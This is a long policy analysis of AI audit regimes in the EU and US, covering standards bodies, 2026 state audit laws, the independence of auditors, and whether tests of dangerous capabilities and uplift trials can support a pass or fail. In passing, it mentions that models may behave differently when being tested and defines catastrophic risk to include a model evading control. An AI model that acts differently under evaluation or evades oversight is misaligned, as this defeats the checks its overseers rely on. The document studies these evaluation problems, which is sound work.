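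The presumption matters more because the providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance. A provider of facial recognition or other biometric systems may also assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise it must use an outside assessor. The committee's text can therefore determine whether any outsider examines the system before it goes on sale.

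The European Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does too little for fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

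Before the act passed, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would probably do the real rule-making. They objected that these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, that consumer and civil-rights groups lacked the resources to take part on equal terms, and that the European Parliament had no binding veto over the result. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC in 2025 and found that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies.

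Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the objection harder to dismiss. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, it held that the public interest in reading such standards justified releasing them. Replying that standards are voluntary is no longer enough if a private committee's document has legal effects.

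The Commission defines the task and checks the result, governments and the Parliament can object, and no standard can authorise what discrimination law forbids. These safeguards, which defenders of the system can cite, work better against a standard that is plainly wrong than against one that leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The draft that is furthest along, prEN 18286, covers the quality-management system that the act requires, including a provider's procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports. Standards of this kind, like ISO/IEC 42001, concern how a company works and set no maximum error rate. If the standards on accuracy and bias also leave acceptable risk undefined, the legislature will have left that decision to a committee, which will have left it to the provider.

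The work is also late. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. prEN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, followed by drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284). CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, for example by allowing some standards to skip the final vote, hoping to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and following a draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

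The act already provided for common specifications if standards were late, but the Commission proposed delaying the obligations instead. The EU has moved those for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Providers fairly complained that they could not design for requirements nobody had spelled out. But because an unelected committee missed a deadline, job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for protections the legislature had already approved.

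### The American measures of 2026

US states have moved ahead of Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that state and international rules for frontier developers repeatedly call for a published safety framework and an assessment of the model's risks. Outside audits are a newer addition, and the 2026 measures differ in what the auditor checks the developer against.

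| Measure | Status | What the audit measures against | Who writes that | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | The act's duties and the developer's own framework | The legislature lists the topics; the developer fills them in | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer; no licence |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 2028 | Metrics and methods that the verifier proposes | Mostly the verifier, within state criteria | Verifiers that the state designates; nobody has to hire one |
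| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | The state law in question, using industry standards where they exist | The legislature and standards bodies | Registered auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Approved 8 April 2026; study only | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Study to consider licensing |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | The company's own safety controls | The company | Undefined |

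### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois was the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

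The legislature itself decided part of what counts as acceptable risk. It defined a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company in Illinois therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones, which settles a point developers have disagreed about.

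Other decisions stay with the developer. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, and how the developer uses national and international standards. It requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum. A developer can raise a threshold that its next model would otherwise cross if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then measure the developer against the new threshold.

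The audit still goes beyond checking paperwork. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The report must address whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. An auditor who finds that a developer ignored its own threshold before a release therefore creates a public record that the attorney general can use.

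The act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could also audit it. The developer picks the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice.

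The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for planning and evidence, but nobody has an equivalent for judging whether a company's biosecurity safeguards work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". But the legislature left a year and a half between the signing and the first audits, and a legal duty gives firms a reason to train people. Whether that is enough time depends on how many specialists leave the developers and evaluators that now employ them.

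### California and who counts as an auditor

California regulated auditors before requiring audits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's final text, under which the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. Verifiers may charge these companies market rates but may not tie their fees to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for example for misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

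No company has to hire one of these verifiers, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a landmark in a California State Senate press release, though the release also described a "voluntary flexible framework". The law gives companies a modest incentive to be audited: if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer with a good audit could show it to a jury, and the plaintiff could argue that the auditor tested the wrong thing.

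An earlier version of the law, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission with a role in writing the audit standards. The final law does not include the commission. Instead, the agency must convene working groups on standards and criteria, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consult "as appropriate" with any of a list of others, including consumer and labour groups, but does not have to give them seats. People who object to industry's dominance of technical committees would have much the same objection to these working groups, although the agency, not the groups, makes the decisions and must publish its criteria.

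The companion law applies more widely. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a registry that the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not examine their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system could not later audit it. An individual may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, nor may they audit work they were responsible for there in the previous 12 months. Auditors must describe the limits of each report, including anything within its scope that they did not assess.

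Registration, unlike a doctor's or an accountant's licence, requires no examination. The applicant supplies a description of its services, any accreditations and its operating procedure. The people it assigns to an audit must together have the necessary skills, and the agency can remove a firm that breaks the rules. A client could therefore learn only after a bad audit that the auditor was incompetent. Accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's requirements on independence, competence and, in most respects, the contents of the report, although those standards don't cover how to test a model.

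The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification similar to the NTIA's "where possible". Where no such standards exist, the auditor uses its own procedure, which the registry publishes with any trade secrets removed. This comes close to making Goodman's advice to "show your work" a legal duty.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the California laws as groundwork for later audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). If she is right, it matters that California will have decided who may audit before deciding what counts as passing.

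### Virginia and Congress

Virginia has only commissioned a study of independent verification organisations. A February draft, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have written them into the state's code, under its information technology agency. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for them is feasible and what it would cost. The governor approved it on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

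The commission's questions are sensible to ask before passing a mandate. They include whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for levels of risk, and whether there is a good way to judge if safeguards work. The commission has to consider licensing verifiers only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

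The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has one subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and another on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body at NIST that tests advanced models. Because it is only a draft, it imposes no duties.

A federal law could replace much of the Illinois regime. The Illinois act requires the state's emergency management agency to name any federal law, regulation or guidance with equivalent or stricter rules on incident reports and independent audits, and developers can then choose to comply with that instead. This partly addresses the complaint that state laws conflict. It also protects the audit requirement, since a weaker federal scheme could not replace it unless Congress overrode the state law.

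### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September comes from the highest public authority of all these measures but involves the least public decision-making. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the board. Six companies signed the agreement, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

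Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since outside auditors are involved. Still, each company writes the internal standards that its auditor will use, and the auditor it chooses doesn't have to meet any common definition of competence or independence.

To show how the gap could matter, Desai describes an evaluator that finds a serious cybersecurity weakness in a model and a developer that disputes the finding or asks for a narrower scope. The accord calls for an independent committee of the board to oversee findings and responses, but the committee can act only on what reaches it. An evaluator that hopes for next year's contract may soften its wording before the committee sees the findings. Desai wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications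 for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. These measures would make the report more trustworthy, but they would not settle how serious a weakness has to be before the company must hold back the model.

Government involvement does not guarantee openness either. The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, urged the President to publish the framework. The argument for public authorities depends on their answering to the people who bear the risk, and those people cannot hold a government to account for a threshold they are not allowed to see.

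### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

Every American measure so far allows a developer to choose and pay its own auditor. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, help new firms enter the market and collect fees from companies that opt in. The clearinghouse would also assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer that disliked a finding could no longer switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

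Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test AI models, so the memo overstates the present problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select. But those institutes cannot do all the testing. The memo also supports using private auditors under public supervision because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies and the weight given to their expertise. That reasoning exposes a weakness in the plan, because any political pressure that reaches an agency can also reach a clearinghouse under it.

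A field experiment in Gujarat, India, supports assigning auditors neutrally. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a trial with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, while other teams rechecked some of the auditors' readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

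The trial changed several things at once, including adding a bonus for accuracy in its second year, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. The auditors in Gujarat also had advantages that auditors of frontier AI lack. Another team could repeat their measurements the next week, and the regulator had already set the limit to compare them with. A clearinghouse would give AI auditors fewer reasons to please the developer, but it would still have to tell them what counts as a failing result.

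The opt-in fee is the other uncertain part. A careful company might join to reassure its customers, while a company with something to hide could stay out and hire its own auditor. Congress could require participation, or federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that stay out.

### The case against mandates

Opponents think that public limits would come too early and be too hard to change. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the technology think tank ITIF, responded in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that voluntary frameworks are "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective at addressing risks". Omaar also argued that the country should encourage companies to hire engineers instead of auditors and lawyers.

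The Illinois act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is an example of what worries them. The number is precise and anyone can apply it, but as training methods improve, a later model could reach the same abilities with less computation and fall outside the law. Two years earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a California bill partly for a similar reason. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether people used it in high-risk settings. A legislature may not return to a poor threshold for years, whereas a company can revise one in a month.

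The state of the science gives this view some support, even as described by people who favour outside assessment. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. A legal limit based on a poor measure can do harm, because developers will train models to do well on that measure and customers will assume that a model that passes is safe.

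Business groups applied the argument to auditors too. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier version of AB 1405 was premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". Consumers could easily mistake a state registration number for a mark of approval, despite the disclaimer the law requires. BSA, the software trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. A company selling in every state might then commission several audits of one product, each in a slightly different format.

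Opponents also expect mandates to help established firms. A frontier audit that costs $1 million is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, but it could stop a start-up from launching. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, as Malackowski and Malackowski note, and OpenAI supported the two California bills. The large developers may welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. They may equally have backed a law because it requires little more than they already do, or because they wanted one state's rules to become the national pattern. The objection is weak in Illinois, which exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from the audit. It is stronger in the market for auditors, where California's treatment of accountants favours already licensed firms over new AI specialists.

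### The reply

Supporters of public limits can grant that the science is immature and still favor legal limits. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk for everyone the model might harm. If no public body sets that level, the developer's executives do, and their decision has no better scientific basis than a regulator's would.

Voluntary frameworks adapt faster than public rules, but companies can weaken them as well as strengthen them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, it followed its own procedures and needed no outside permission. Under a public limit, it would first have had to persuade someone outside the company.

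To reduce the danger of locking in bad practice, lawmakers can also put the tolerable result in the law and leave the test to a standard that experts revise. Similarly, the arsenic limit stayed the same while laboratories found better ways to measure arsenic. Lawmakers can order reviews too. SB 813 requires California's agency to keep its criteria up to date, and from 2029 an Illinois agency must report each year on any changes the act needs.

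*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's 2025 law for frontier developers, defends a more gradual course. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma: early rules may entrench bad policy, and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's answer was to have companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and to give government bodies powers to check the claims. Legislators can then use that evidence when they write stricter rules. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI, but the law it defends puts real duties on both companies.

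The gradual course is reasonable as long as the later steps happen. But disclosure can just as easily become permanent, since companies get used to it and legislators can claim to have dealt with the problem. The record so far is concerning. EU lawmakers wrote "acceptable" into the law but left others to decide what it means. Illinois defined a catastrophe but not how likely one may be, and New York City requires employers to publish an impact ratio but sets no minimum for it. These authorities had the democratic standing to set limits but mostly declined to, probably because the evidence was thin and the subject divisive, which are also the reasons standards committees decline.

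Public authorities can also withdraw a limit, as may soon happen with the four-fifths rule for hiring. A technical committee with members from many countries would be slower to do so. But supporters see the power to reverse a decision as part of what makes it democratic, and if the rule goes, job applicants who want it back can at least campaign for it.

A developer could propose its own threshold and defend it to a regulator, which would accept or reject it and publish its reasons. This would be a middle course between setting a number in statute and letting the developer choose alone. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly assesses the safety case that each operator submits. An Illinois auditor would then check the company against a threshold that a public official had approved, and the company would need new approval to raise it. The regulator would need staff who could judge arguments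 about biological risk, and it would compete with auditors and developers for the same small group of people.

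## Whether tests of dangerous capabilities can support a pass or fail

A limit on dangerous capabilities is useful to an auditor only if a test can show whether a model exceeds it. Critics of fixed criteria think it is too early to assume that tests can do this. Where experts have not agreed on how to measure a capability, these critics want auditors to report their methods, findings and uncertainty without giving a pass or fail.

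*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supports part of this view. It offers 33 guidelines for experiments that compare people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, a field it describes as having virtually no established standards. Under one guideline, researchers should report an effect's size with its margin of error, and call the evidence "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "non-significant".

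Accountants already sell a service like this. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the steps in advance, such as checking fifty invoices with the customers who received them. The accountant then reports the result of each step without giving an opinion on the accounts.

Test findings can lead a developer to change a model even without a pass or fail verdict. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused the requests in one misuse test when the outer layer of filters was switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. But SecureBio's findings did not determine whether the model was safe enough to release, and OpenAI made that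 decision.

### Whether the test measures the right ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability specified in the criterion. Anthropic's first weapons threshold, for example, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background. A multiple-choice quiz on virology measures whether the model knows some virology. An auditor who uses the quiz to decide whether a model crosses the threshold assumes that a model with this knowledge can pass it on to such a person, and that the person can then act on it.

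*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example from mathematics. Exams taken without a calculator use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

To find out how common such problems are, the researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its paper concluded.

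Most of the papers (78 percent) defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53 percent presented evidence of construct validity.

These counts are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. They also describe published benchmarks on every subject, from reasoning to coding, and private tests for weapons risks may be better or worse. Still, an auditor should be wary of adding a pass mark to a typical benchmark. If the mark is 70 percent and the model scores 71, the auditor needs to know whether a second run might give 68.

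*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check validity that come from psychology. Convergent validity requires that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires that those scores track one another more closely than they track scores on tests of other abilities. If models' scores on three virology tests tracked their scores in French grammar as closely as they tracked one another, the virology tests would probably be measuring general ability.

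Neither check shows that a novice using the model would succeed at a task, so some researchers have tested novices directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with access to several leading models outscored those without on seven of eight benchmarks. They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. An auditor who saw only this study might conclude that the models gave novices a lot of dangerous help.

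### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far of whether that help carries over to physical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

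For eight weeks, the participants worked on their own, without technical instruction, on laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

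Other results weakly suggest some benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose that analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

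The trial was too small for the low success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, in which case 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

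The researchers assigned people at random, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the models rather than to the kind of person who likes using them. The result is harder to apply to other people, tasks and models. Unlike a real attacker, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also had less time than a determined attacker might, and the models they used are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find more uplift.

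Trials like this one are also slow. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, by a co-author's count (METR, 2026). There are usually only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later, which would have been too soon for an eight-week trial to finish.

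The co-author therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quick tests that developers run before each release are still informative. A company could tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem, but this would not work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot take back the copies.

### Whether the tester found the model's best performance

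Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, is harder to judge when people are part of the test. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants given models never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images and might have identified what was going wrong.

An uplift trial measures the model together with its users' skill. That is reasonable for a criterion about novices, because the threat scenario includes unskilled users. But a real novice could practise for a year, or use a tool that someone more skilled had built on the model, so the trial may underestimate the danger. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, and evaluators have no settled solution to this problem, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier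 AI development?*.

Failing a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence than passing one, because a more skilled tester might get the same model to complete the task. If a model completes the task under fair conditions, it has the ability, and better testing technique will not reverse that finding. An auditor therefore needs much less evidence to defend a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold than a finding that it is below the threshold.

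### When models reach the top of the scale

Saturation makes it even harder to show that a model is below a threshold. A test is saturated when the best models score at or near its maximum. While models did much worse than experts on biology questions, a developer could reasonably cite the low scores as evidence that its model would not help an attacker much. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. After that, developers could no longer use the questions to show that a model was below the threshold. High scores did not establish that a model was above it either, since models with excellent scores made no clear difference to success in the laboratory trial.

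The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has met the same problem in computer security. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. It then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them.

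If a developer's threshold were "can break into a network of this kind without human help", an auditor could report with confidence that both models had crossed it. The auditor could not tell from this range how far past it they were or which was more dangerous. A developer that had tied its criterion to the April range would have needed a new criterion before the end of the year.

Government testers often publish the results of dangerous-capability tests without a pass or fail. In July, AISI and its American counterpart at NIST tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on tasks that included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model's success rate with those of other models, with 95 percent intervals.

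### Six successes against nine

Suppose a developer runs an imaginary trial of a new model with 75 novices in each group. Six succeed without the model (8 percent) and nine succeed with it (12 percent), so the estimated uplift is 4 percentage points. A simple formula gives the 95 percent interval:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is about 4.9 points, and 1.96 times that is 9.6, so the interval runs from about −6 to 14 points.

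The interval includes zero, so the developer announces "no significant uplift". This is correct, but many readers will think the uplift is small, which the trial has not shown. The model might have raised novices' success rate from 8 percent to more than 20 percent. The developer would need about 880 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 8 to 12 percent.

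Whether the model passes depends on how the criterion treats this uncertainty.

| Criterion | Who has to prove their case | Verdict on this trial | How often it errs with 75 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the model if the whole interval is above zero | Anyone who thinks the model is dangerous | Pass | Passes a model that doubles success from 8 to 16 percent about two times in three |
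| Pass the model only if the top of the interval is below 10 points | The developer | Fail | Fails a model that gives no help at all about two times in five |
| Pass the model only if the top of the interval is below 15 points | The developer | Pass | Passes a model that doubles success about one time in four |

The developer could satisfy the first criterion by running a smaller trial, because fewer participants make the confidence interval wider and a significant result less likely. Under the other two, a developer with a harmless model has a reason to pay for a bigger trial. This is a strong argument for requiring the developer to prove that uplift is below a limit. The requirement would cost more and sometimes delay a harmless model.

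A significance threshold that is sensible for research on whether AI helps people can be a poor one for deciding whether a model is safe. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI, to limit false discoveries in a young field. If an auditor used that threshold in the first row of the table, a model that doubles novices' success would pass about nine times in ten.

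A criterion also has to specify whether its limit applies to the difference between aided and unaided success rates or to their ratio. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the same formula gives an interval of roughly −9 to 6 percentage points for the difference, which would meet the ten-point limit, but the ratio could be as high as 2.62. When few novices succeed unaided, a large ratio can amount to a difference of only a few percentage points, and a regulator might care about either.

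Choosing a limit of 5, 10 or 15 points requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a five-fold uplift. Estimates like this, which link uplift to harm, are informed guesswork, but a regulator could use them to explain its choice of limit.

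### A pass mark that a company has used

Amazon has already applied a fixed rule to a model before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. In it, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only the internet. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

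Under the rule, uplift was "material" if the model raised scores on any measure by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10 percent of the scale. This had to hold both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and the model fell below the threshold in a repeat test.

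The rule is much easier to audit than a promise not to "significantly help" an attacker, because the company published it and two auditors with the same scores would reach the same verdict. But it resembles the first row of the table. With roughly 120 to 140 people for each type of weapon, a worrying effect could miss statistical significance, and the rule would then count it as below the threshold. The experts also scored plans that nobody carried out, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a better plan is more likely to succeed.

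The verdict depended heavily on which measure Amazon chose. Experts also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. By that measure, the model exceeded its threshold for all four types of weapon.

### Deciding with imperfect tests

People who don't want to wait for criteria reply that developers release models whether or not the science is ready, so someone at the company is already applying a standard, even if it is unwritten. If the company discloses that standard, outsiders can see who had to prove what, object to the limit and notice when it changes.

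Under the executive order of 2 June, the US government is developing a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, with a threshold that outsiders cannot examine. Models that reach it become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to them before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Some of the tests probably have to be secret, but the government could, without helping an attacker, publish how much uncertainty it tolerates and who bears the burden of proof.

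An auditor can pass or fail a model and still attach the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues recommend. For a dangerous capability, an auditor might report that a model passed a ten-point limit, along with the size of the trial, the models used, and how much training the users received. The auditor might also specify that the result lapses when the developer releases a stronger model. This report would contain everything the critics of fixed criteria want disclosed, and a regulator could also see what the result means under a rule that people can debate.

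On present evidence, tests can support a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, at least for abilities the model can demonstrate by itself, such as breaking into a simulated network. They give much weaker support to a finding that a model is safely below the threshold, especially when the harm depends on what a person does in a laboratory. In those cases, a disclosed criterion is still better than none, provided that an inconclusive result does not count as a pass.

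Better evidence could change this. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and enough participants to rule out an uplift that a regulator would find unacceptable. If they repeated it for several generations of models, they could check whether the quick tests had predicted the results. A quick test that kept predicting them could support a pass between trials. If the predictions kept failing, the critics would be right that auditors should report the results of quick tests only as findings, without a pass or fail. Independent teams should also apply the same criterion to the same model to see whether they reach the same verdict. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and people who could run it were scarcer than money.

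## Whether fixed bias criteria change what employers do

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, making it the longest test so far of a fixed criterion written for one use of AI. Its supporters expected employers to publish their impact ratios and applicants to avoid employers with poor ones, which would give employers and software vendors a reason to adopt fairer tools. Three groups of researchers and the New York State Comptroller have examined how the law works in practice. They learned a lot about who publishes audits and how good those audits are, but none could measure whether selection became fairer.

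### Few employers have published an audit

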